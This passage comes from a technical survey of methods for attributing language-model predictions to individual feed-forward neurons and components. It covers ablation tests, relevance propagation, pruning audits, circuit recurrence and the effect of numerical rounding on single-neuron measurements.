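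Dividing by the net is riskier in methods that pass credit back through several layers. In the example, the shares of the net are 100, 80, 60 and 60 per cent, plus five of −40 per cent, which add up to 500 per cent ignoring signs. Three such steps could multiply the amount of credit by 125. Chen and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum for the denominator. Oskin's count divides only once, so errors don't compound in this way.

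The count also depends on what one treats as a component. When Oskin counted whole attention heads instead of channels, the count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the components rose from 27 to 45 per cent. A related paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), attributes almost the entire answer to the last few feed-forward layers and essentially none of it to attention. The two results are compatible, because other channels in the same attention layer could cancel those that raise the logit.

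### Removing the largest contributors

Oskin then zeroed the largest contributors at the position where the model makes its prediction. Removing 32 changed the typical prediction, and removing 128 changed nearly all predictions. Removing the same number of random components never changed more than 5 per cent of predictions. The largest contributors therefore include components that matter far more than average.

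Oskin also removed components from the top of the ranking down to find the fewest whose removal changes the prediction. The median was 13, but this covers only the 73 per cent of predictions that could be changed. The rest did not change at any point up to the removal of the components that make up 90 per cent of the net. In a smaller check, removing more components restored the original answer for 28 per cent of the predictions that could be changed. Oskin says, roughly, that a prediction has thirteen components it cannot survive losing, which is too strong.

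If removal simply subtracted contributions, the logit would fall by their sum. It actually fell by much less:

| Components removed | Fall in the logit as a share of the contributions removed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components. Some of it could also come from normalization, which the test does not separate from self-repair.

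A single component's share of the contributions to a token correlated moderately (0.60) with the damage from deleting it. Deleting a component with a share below 5 per cent caused a drop of about a third of a logit, compared with about 0.8 for a share of 5 to 15 per cent. The ranking was also biased towards late layers. The later half of the network had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed 32 per cent of predictions, compared with 29 per cent for the earlier half.

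Any large disturbance can lower a logit, so Oskin also measured specificity, which is the fall in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits. The table compares three rankings.

| Ranking | 4 components removed | 16 components removed | 64 components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
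| Activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Removing the components ranked highest by signed contribution did the most specific damage every time. The absolute ranking includes components that lower the predicted token's logit, and removing these tends to raise it. The activation ranking favors highly active components regardless of their effect on the predicted token, so removing them disturbs many logits.

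Even the fall in the predicted token's logit can be a poor measure of damage, because normalization usually scales up what remains after a removal. Suppose the predicted token has a logit of 10 and its nearest rival has 8. If every logit grows by 10 per cent, they become 11 and 8.8. The predicted token's logit has risen by 1, but its lead has grown by only 0.2. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by this lead, called the margin.

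Oskin describes the side effect as a shift common to all logits, which the margin would cancel. A change of scale does alter the margin, as the example shows, but usually much less than it alters a large logit. Neither can reverse the margin's sign, so the sign always shows whether the prediction has changed.

The raw logit and the margin typically gave different directions for the effect in only 3 per cent of cases in Oskin's own model, but in up to 45 per cent in the original GPT-2, where the predicted token's logit was typically −77.8. A 1 per cent change in scale would move such a logit by about 0.8. Removing GPT-2's largest positive contributors appeared to help the predicted token when the effect was measured by raw logits.

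### Searching for a small set that is enough

To test whether a set of components was sufficient for a prediction, Oskin zeroed every other neuron and attention channel at the predicting position. The kept components recomputed their activations from what remained, and the network processed all other positions as usual. The kept attention channels could therefore still bring in information that the full network had computed at those positions.

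The components that make up 90 per cent of the net usually fail this test. When Oskin kept only the components that the accounting identifies, the model gave the same answer on 33 per cent of predictions. A neuron may contribute a lot in the intact model but have little activation once the components that drive it are gone. Oskin therefore searched for sufficient sets in three steps:

1. Start with the shortest run of top contributors whose removal changes the prediction, or with the whole 90 per cent set if there is no such run.
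2. If the set doesn't reproduce the token, find the member whose output has fallen furthest below its normal level. Add the components that normally supply its input, and repeat until the model predicts the token. The prediction itself counts as a member here, supplied by the top contributors.
3. Remove members in groups, starting with those that matter least to the margin, until the set can't lose any one of them.

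Oskin began with 150 predictions and excluded the 12 per cent on which the token's embedding alone produced the right answer. The search succeeded on 115 of the others, with a median of eight components. On these 115, the same number of top contributors reproduced the token 7 per cent of the time, and as many random components never did.

The comparison favours the search, because every step checks whether the output is still the known answer. The search shows that a small sufficient set exists, but it can't predict a token. Random sets are also a weak control, because the search covers about $10^{32}$ possible sets of eight. A harder test would run the same search for a token the model did not predict, to see whether small sets can produce wrong answers just as easily.

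Oskin tested whether the sets produce their token regardless of context by moving them to positions where the intact model predicts a different token. The sets still produced their original token 7 per cent of the time. In 89 per cent of cases they produced neither that token nor the intact model's prediction, so most sets depend on their context. In one example, the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". A set of 18 components is sufficient for this prediction, and removing just one of them, an attention channel in layer 1, from the intact model changes it. That channel drives a neuron in layer 10, which drives a layer-11 neuron that promotes "have" more than any other token.

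As in the ReLU example, the same prediction can have several sufficient sets. Oskin ran the search again from random components and found sets of the same median size almost as often. On average, the two searches' sets shared 31 per cent of their combined members, far more than random sets would, but a fifth of the pairs shared no members.

Zeroing the other components also makes the test easier, because it deletes the contributions against the token. Oskin kept the components that the accounting identifies and replaced the rest. This preserved 33 per cent of predictions when the replacements were zeros, 5 per cent when they were the components' averages and 3 per cent when they were values from other inputs. The choice of replacement mattered much less in the test of necessity. Replacing the identified components instead changed 81 per cent of predictions with zeros, 74 per cent with averages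 and 75 per cent with values from other inputs.

Oskin also tested replacing each layer's missing output with what a fixed linear map predicts from the layer's input. With this replacement, a simpler search found sets with a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. Small sets therefore exist under both replacements, but the searches were run separately, so a set that works with zeros may not work with the map.

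Adding the components that the top contributors depend on did not solve the problem either. Oskin traced inputs backwards, keeping at each step the components that supply 90 per cent of a neuron's net input, and obtained a graph of 736 components, 1.6 per cent of the model. The links were real, since removing a neuron's eight main sources reduced its activation to about a third, while removing random ones had almost no effect. Yet keeping only the graph preserved 60 per cent of predictions, against 65 per cent for the same number of top contributors. In an earlier run with only 28 predictions, the graph had appeared to do better, preserving 54 per cent against 32 per cent.

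### Twelve models trained by others

Oskin repeated the measurements on 12 models from other developers, and the table gives medians. "Components removed" is the shortest run of top contributors whose removal changes the prediction, and "components kept" is the size of the sufficient set. The last column shows how often the same number of top contributors reproduces the token.

| Model | 90% of net | 90% of absolute total | Components removed | Components kept | Top contributors reproduce token |
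|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 1% |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 7% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 60 | 39,802 | 8 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 55,140 | 8 | 4 | 15% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 | 22% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76 | 62,299 | 14 | 2 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 | 2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 136 | 50,564 | 26 | 2 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 115,729 | 12 | 3 | 12% |
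| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 21% |

All 12 models show a gap between the net and absolute counts. The gap is smallest in OPT, the only one that uses ReLU. Oskin also trained a ReLU version of the main model, and its absolute count was 3,133 instead of 23,971, so the amount of cancellation depends partly on the activation function.

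In Mistral 7B, keeping two components is typically enough to produce a token, but changing a prediction typically requires removing 34. These results are compatible because the two kept components have almost no competition, while removing 34 leaves hundreds of thousands in place. The medians for kept components exclude predictions on which the search failed, so they may describe the predictions that are easiest to reproduce. The search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5 7B and 60 of 150 in Llama-3.2 1B.

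In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was sufficient for 49 of 134 predictions. In 31 of those 49, the largest contributor was not sufficient on its own. Oskin examined 37 single-component cases from another search, and most were predictions of punctuation or common function words. A component that produced a full stop also did so at 8 of 12 other positions where a full stop came next. Such a component may be able to produce a full stop almost anywhere, so identifying it does little to explain why the model ended a particular sentence where it did.

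In each model, between 79 and 100 per cent of the components in the sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits made of individual neurons vary a great deal within the same task, more than circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. But some groups of neurons recur, such as the about 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found with gradients and used to control subject–verb agreement.

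In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search for recurring groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". They measured how much removing neurons changed the next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually gave almost zero. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, and removing all of them except the six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt gave 0.053.

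That test is much easier to pass than Oskin's because it left attention and the other 26 feed-forward layers intact. Even so, Shilov and colleagues found a group that was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer for only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. The figure was 3.3 per cent when they required the group to account for at least 12 layers.

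## Feed-forward neurons ranked by gradient and relevance methods in large language models

Oskin's counts use direct contributions, which leave out a neuron's indirect effects through later layers. A gradient includes both direct and indirect effects. For example, if raising a neuron's activation by 1 adds 1 to a logit directly and also raises a later neuron's activation by 2, and each unit of that later activation adds 3 to the logit, then the gradient of the logit with respect to the first neuron's activation is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

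One method scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this kind of score on Inception. In language models, researchers often multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts instead. They call this attribution patching because it estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each component. Both methods assume that the gradient stays constant as the activation changes, which is risky in a network with dozens of layers.

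### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to find the neurons behind single facts, described in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, a 12-layer language model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored its 36,864 feed-forward neurons with integrated gradients, raising activations from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and using the probability of the right answer as the output.

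The formula as written changes only one neuron at a time. The score would then equal the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron, which a single run of the network can measure with less computation. In practice, the method probably scaled many neurons together, since it took only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and treating every neuron separately would have required over six million gradient calculations in that time. If it did scale neurons together, the scores may not match the effects of removing neurons one at a time.

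A neuron can also score highly because of a prompt's grammar or wording. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote several versions of each prompt and kept only neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score on most versions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five, so this figure does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

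Zeroing these neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation and filtered in the same way lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent. The neurons chosen by activation were also much less specific. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 1.92 of them on average, but only 0.09 knowledge neurons.

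Ranking neurons by activation is a weak baseline, though, as it was in Inception. Zeroing the knowledge neurons also left about 71 per cent of the answer's probability, so most of what BERT needs to produce the answer does not depend on them. Dai and colleagues also changed the output weights of about four neurons to replace one answer with another. BERT then gave the new answer 34 per cent of the time, and never did so when they edited random neurons.

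### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with a rule for dividing credit. It divides the quantity to be explained, such as a logit, among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons below that. The conservation rule requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the same total.

In the simplest version, each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received from each input. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input of neuron $j$, then

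$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

Suppose neurons A and B feed two neurons in the next layer, C with a relevance of 3 and D with a relevance of 5. The table shows how A and B share these amounts.

| | Contribution to C | Share of C's relevance | Contribution to D | Share of D's relevance | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

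The total is 8 in both layers. If A had contributed 4 to C and B had contributed −3, the same rule would have given A a relevance of 12 from C and B −9. These still add up to 3, but they are inflated because the rule divides by a small net sum. One variant of the rule limits this by adding a small amount to the denominator, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built relevance propagation into attribution patching. For a neuron with activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the other, the score is

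$$\mathrm{RelP} = (a' - a)\,\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the neuron's relevance per unit of activation. It takes the place of the gradient, and computing it takes one backward pass in which some parts of the network count as constants. These are the normalization scale, the attention weights and part of each activation function.

The activation function SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, is an example of why this can help. It multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = -1.28$ the output is −0.28 and the gradient is almost zero, because the function has its minimum there. Gradient times input therefore gives a score of almost zero, although setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. If we hold the factor at its current value, 0.22, we get the correct score of −0.28.

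Gated layers need one more rule. If a neuron's activation is the product of 2 and 3, gradient times value gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores total 12, twice the activation. The half rule halves both scores, which restores conservation.

Because RelP holds these values constant, it includes only some of a neuron's effects through later layers. Holding the normalization scale fixed leaves out the main effect of entropy neurons, and holding the attention weights fixed leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend.

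Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped. RelP agreed with patching better than the plain gradient did, most clearly for feed-forward layers and the residual stream. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the gradient.

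The difference is large, but each score was for the output of a whole layer at one token position. An estimate can be accurate for a layer but wrong for its individual neurons if their errors cancel out. A few large values can also dominate a correlation of this kind. In GPT-2 Small, the plain gradient does particularly badly in places such as the first feed-forward layer.

### Seven rankings tested by removing rows

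A ranking of neurons should put the ones a model can do without at the bottom. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They zeroed rows of the weight matrices in attention and feed-forward layers. Each row produces one output dimension of its matrix, so zeroing the row removes that output.

Only some rows therefore belong to feed-forward neurons. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, two thirds of the 1.38 million rows do, with two rows per neuron because the layers are gated. Each of the others computes part of attention or a single coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output.

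Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows of a model together in seven ways. Three rankings used the model's next-token loss: integrated gradients, relevance propagation, and the average of a row's positions in those two lists. The other four were the average size of a row's weights, its average activation, random order, and a row-level version of Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. Wanda's developers meant it for choosing individual weights, so a poor result for rows is weak evidence of how well it does that.

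They measured the damage with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of one in ten. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score about 128,000. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on eight tests of reading and reasoning, on which the intact model scores 67.1 per cent.

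| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 5% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 5% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 12.6 | 66 | 3.3 million | 39.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 | 38.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 71.3 | 830 | 611,000 | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 29.9% |
| Wanda, by row | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 28.5% |
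| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 | 31.6% |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1.05 million | 21,800 | 30.8% |

The combined ranking and integrated gradients are clearly the best at finding the rows whose removal harms the model least. Removing the lowest 30 per cent by the combined ranking still does heavy damage, cutting the typical probability of the right token from about 9 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A perplexity of 830 is much better than 139,874, but the model with rows removed by relevance propagation did no better on the eight tests than one with random rows removed.

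The table's results for random scores vary widely by chance. "Lowest" and "highest" mean nothing for these scores, yet removing 5 per cent of the rows gave a perplexity of 5,647 in one case and 101 in the other, each averaged over three draws. A few rows seem able to ruin the model, so perplexity depends heavily on whether a random set includes them.

Removing the highest-ranked rows shows less difference between the methods. Removing the top 5 per cent by mean activation did about as much damage as removing the top 5 per cent by integrated gradients. Mean activation apparently ranks some important rows near the top, but it also ranks many important rows near the bottom.

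Eswar and colleagues summarize each ranking by its validity gap, which is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows. Relevance propagation has the largest gap on LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 8.3 million, although removing its lowest rows did far more damage than removing those of the other two loss-based methods. A model with a perplexity in the millions is ruined whatever the exact figure, yet differences between such figures affect the gap far more than the difference between 66 and 830 after removing the lowest rows.

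In all five models, removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent did far less damage with the three loss-based rankings than with the other four. Relevance propagation did better than integrated gradients in the two smallest models and worse in the other three. The one exception at lower rates was in Gemma-3-12B, where removing the lowest 10 per cent by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at the intact model's 19.0, while the loss-based rankings raised it to between 36 and 57. Some of the rows removed by Wanda or mean activation may belong to the part of the model that processes images, which would be inactive on text.

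### Repeatable rankings and the choice of layers

One way to check a ranking without much computation is to make it again from different text and see whether it changes. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings made from 8 text samples with rankings made from 128. The overlap in the table is the number of rows in the lowest 30 per cent of both lists, divided by the number in either.

| Ranking of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Rank correlation | Overlap of lowest 30% | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
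|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, by row | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The two most repeatable rankings did the most damage. Wanda's scores depend on the weights, which are the same for any text, and on the typical size of each input, which eight samples are enough to estimate. The scores don't depend on how well the model predicts the next token. Ranking the rows by their order in the model's file would be just as uninformative, yet perfectly repeatable. The loss-based scores depend on the model's particular predictions, so they vary more from sample to sample.

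Instability isn't a good sign in itself, however. Of the three loss-based rankings, relevance propagation was the least repeatable and did the most damage.

The rankings also differ in where they place importance. The loss-based methods place most of it in early and middle layers, while weight size and Wanda place more of it in late ones. A ranking could therefore do well just by choosing rows from the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as a given ranking did, but picked the rows within each layer at random.

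| Perplexity, 30% of rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, same number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| Random rows from anywhere | 762,286 | 7.2 million |

For integrated gradients, the choice of layers and the choice of rows within them both matter. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, taking rows from the right layers reduces perplexity from 762,286 to 1,301, and picking the right rows within those layers reduces it further to 98. The choice of layers accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement in average loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

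Relevance propagation did worse than its own control in both models. It identified layers where rows could be removed, but within those layers, removing random rows was slightly to considerably safer than removing the rows it ranked lowest. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the combined ranking's 66 and conclude that the choice of layers alone doesn't explain that result. This is correct for the combined ranking, but it leaves out that relevance propagation did worse than its own control.

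Another control supports the same conclusion. Averaging the relevance ranking with a shuffled copy of the integrated gradients ranking lowered perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B from 830 to 119. Since adding noise to the relevance ranking reduced the damage, that ranking must place some important rows near the very bottom. The audit used AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that treats attention differently from RelP, so RelP might not share this fault.

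Eswar and colleagues also suggest that rows on which the two methods disagree carry the stronger signal. Removing rows that were in the lowest 30 per cent by relevance propagation but not by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the combined ranking. But the two methods' lists share about two thirds of their rows, so this set contains only about 10 per cent of the model's rows. Removing 10 per cent by the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 16, which suggests that the drop from 66 to 28 came from removing fewer rows.

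### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Removing hundreds of thousands of rows tests the bottom of a ranking, whereas research on circuits tests the top by keeping only the highest-ranked units. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were poor units for this purpose and instead used features that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations. In the small model Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

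Arora and colleagues found that neurons can do as well as learned features in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored "have" than "has". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, each with one singular and one plural subject. They then kept the top units, set the rest to their averages, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

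Two changes closed the gap between neurons and features. The first was to use the activations that enter the down-projection instead of the coordinates of the layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used. With integrated gradients as the score, this switch made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations are more natural units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. The down-projection then spreads each neuron over all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so preserving even one neuron's effect may require keeping many of them.

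The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP. A circuit of about 200 neurons then scored nearly perfectly on both faithfulness (tested by keeping only the circuit) and completeness (tested by removing it). RelP also needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

In this test, the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The attention layers still work as usual, and the other neurons keep their average activations, which include everything the sentences have in common. Finding so few among the model's 458,752 neurons is still a strong result, and passing both tests is harder than showing only that a set is sufficient, as Oskin's searches did.

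The same method can find neurons with recognizable functions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer. Scaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. However, they chose the 23 neurons by hand and say circuits of this size are still too large for people to interpret easily.

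### Whether circuits recur and belong to one task

A circuit that works on average may poorly describe what happens on any single prompt. It may also consist of neurons the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani checked both possibilities in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles, science questions and supplying the right name.

Each example's circuit is the top 10 per cent of units, ranked on that example by either RelP or a version of integrated gradients. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the circuits from its 1,000 examples. The table gives results for circuits made of neurons and for those made of larger components, namely attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy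 lost by removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Circuit | Reuse, integrated gradients | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, integrated gradients | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Larger components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

Removing the larger components hurts all tasks about equally, while removing a neuron circuit hurts its own task much more than the others. The average necessity of the neuron circuits was about 0.5 for both methods. Replacing neurons with averages instead of zeros gave 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.45 for RelP.

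The fixed cut-off partly explains the low reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 per cent is about 24,000 neurons. If a task depends on only a few hundred of them, most neurons in each example's circuit are irrelevant to the task and could easily change between examples. Reuse was also low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent, but that is still about 2,400 neurons. Their result shows that long lists of neurons vary between examples, but it doesn't establish whether the 200 most important neurons also vary.

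In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were also only partly specific to their tasks. When a task's own circuit was removed, addition lost all of its accuracy and three other tasks lost between 55 and 72 per cent of theirs. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent.

Supplying a name was an exception, because removing that task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples. Keeping only units that recur, as Dai and colleagues also did, can therefore discard the ones that determine the answer.

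Circuits made of learned features were still inconsistent in Gemma 2 2B. Reuse averaged 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The feature circuits were about as necessary and as specific as the neuron circuits, with a tenth as many units (226 against 2,242). They would have been smaller anyway, because the cut-off kept a fixed percentage of each kind of unit and far fewer features than neurons received a score. Their smaller size therefore does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are just as sparse as features.

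The two scoring methods often chose different neurons for the same task. The overlap between their circuits, measured as in the audit, was only 0.16, which for two lists of 2,000 neurons means about 550 in common. Yet removing either method's circuit did similar damage. Removing the shared neurons may account for most of that damage, or the model may depend on many more neurons than either list contains. Removing the shared and unshared neurons separately would help distinguish these explanations.

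## Whether the importance of a single neuron or connection can be measured

Most of the tests so far evaluate a ranking by removing the components it lists and measuring the effect. This works only if the measurement is accurate, which is hard to achieve when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and most of them barely change the output. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) concludes that the importance of a single neuron can't be measured reliably in a small reasoning model. Some of the evidence for this may be rounding error, and other experiments have found single neurons with large effects.

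### Single neurons and groups in a reasoning model

Mishra tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Mishra removed neurons individually and in groups, and measured the change in loss on the reasoning tokens for maths problems the model had solved correctly.

Mishra disturbed the network by about the size of a rounding error to find the smallest change worth interpreting, and set that threshold at 0.0001. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the threshold. Mishra also ranked neurons and groups on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings.

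| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Removing more neurons usually changes the loss more, while the rounding error probably stays about the same size, so larger groups are easier to rank. Mishra recommends measuring groups of about 100 neurons or more.

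A further test compared the effect of removing each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons individually. The sum was negative for every group, which suggests that removing any of them would lower the loss. But removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons.

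### Cancellation or rounding error

Cancellation alone can't explain the disagreement. If removing one neuron raises the loss by 5 and removing another lowers it by 4, the effects mostly cancel, but their signed sum of 1 already includes the cancellation. The group effect can differ from the sum only if the neurons interact or the measurements are wrong. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general formula, which in the notation used earlier is

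$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T),$$

where $I(T)$ is the interaction among the components in $T$. A group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, so interactions that are individually tiny could outweigh the single effects. Such interactions can be large between attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 heads lowered the lead of the right name by 3.68 logits, less than the drop of about 4.7 from replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

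Simple pairwise interactions don't fit Mishra's results well, though. If removing 100 neurons typically raises the loss by 1 unit, the effects of removing each neuron alone sum to about −9.5 units, so interactions must add 10.5. A group of 30 has 30 per cent as many neurons as a group of 100 but only 9 per cent as many pairs. If all pairs interact about equally, removing 30 neurons should therefore change the loss by roughly −2.9 + 0.9 = −2 units, which is twice the size of the effect of removing 100. But Mishra reports that the size of the effect grows with the size of the group.

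Rounding error is a simpler explanation. The model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bfloat16 stores as 1. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078, so 1.003 is rounded down to 1 and 1.004 is rounded up to 1.0078. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the error arises when the hardware rounds results to 16 bits between calculations, and that the error grows from layer to layer. Removing a neuron can therefore change the rounding in every later layer, whatever the neuron does.

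All 50 sums were negative, which suggests that the measurements share an error. If the real effects were negligible and each measurement had its own random error, about half of the sums would be negative. The shared error may come from the intact model's loss, since each effect is a difference from that loss.

For example, suppose removing any one neuron raises the true loss by 0.000002, but rounding makes the intact model's measured loss 0.00002 too high. Each neuron's measured effect is then −0.000018, and the effects of 100 neurons sum to −0.0018. Removing all 100 together raises the true loss by 0.0002, and the measured effect is 0.00018 because the rounding error is subtracted only once. As in Mishra's experiment, the group effect has the opposite sign to the sum and is a tenth its size, even though these neurons neither cancel nor interact.

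This doesn't prove that rounding caused the result, but repeating the measurements in 32-bit precision would be a good test. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on maths problems under different hardware settings. In bfloat16, the model's text varied between settings on more than 90 per cent of the problems, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit precision.

It is also unclear how Mishra measured the effects of single neurons. The paper describes removing neurons but also gives attribution patching as its method for neurons. Attribution patching estimates effects from gradients instead of subtracting one loss from another, so it would avoid this error, but its estimates can be wrong where the gradient isn't constant. If Mishra used it, the disagreement in sign could come from the estimates and would not show that the neurons' real effects cancel.

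The gradient estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the effects of actual removal, in a sample drawn from across the ranking. Mishra judged this too low to rely on for individual neurons. But no estimate could have predicted the effects of removing single neurons that well if they had been only rounding error. Removing the top 1 per cent of neurons by importance, about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups. That averages 0.00028 per neuron, well above the level of rounding error. So a method may find a set of neurons that matters even if it can't rank typical neurons.

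### Why some single neurons have large effects

Mishra's result is compatible with the finding that one or two neurons account for more than half of a true/false verdict. Mishra's median describes a typical neuron, whereas Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons that stood out. The experiments also measured different things.

Mishra measured the loss over whole solutions to maths problems, which contain many kinds of token. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 on one token in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere, its average effect is 0.00002, which is below the floor. The verdict experiment measured only the answer token, where the chosen neurons matter most.

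It also measured a lead in logits instead of a loss. If only two tokens are possible and the correct one leads by 8 logits, reducing the lead to 7 raises the loss by only about 0.0006, while reducing it from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 0.38. A neuron can therefore greatly change a confident model's logits without noticeably changing its loss.

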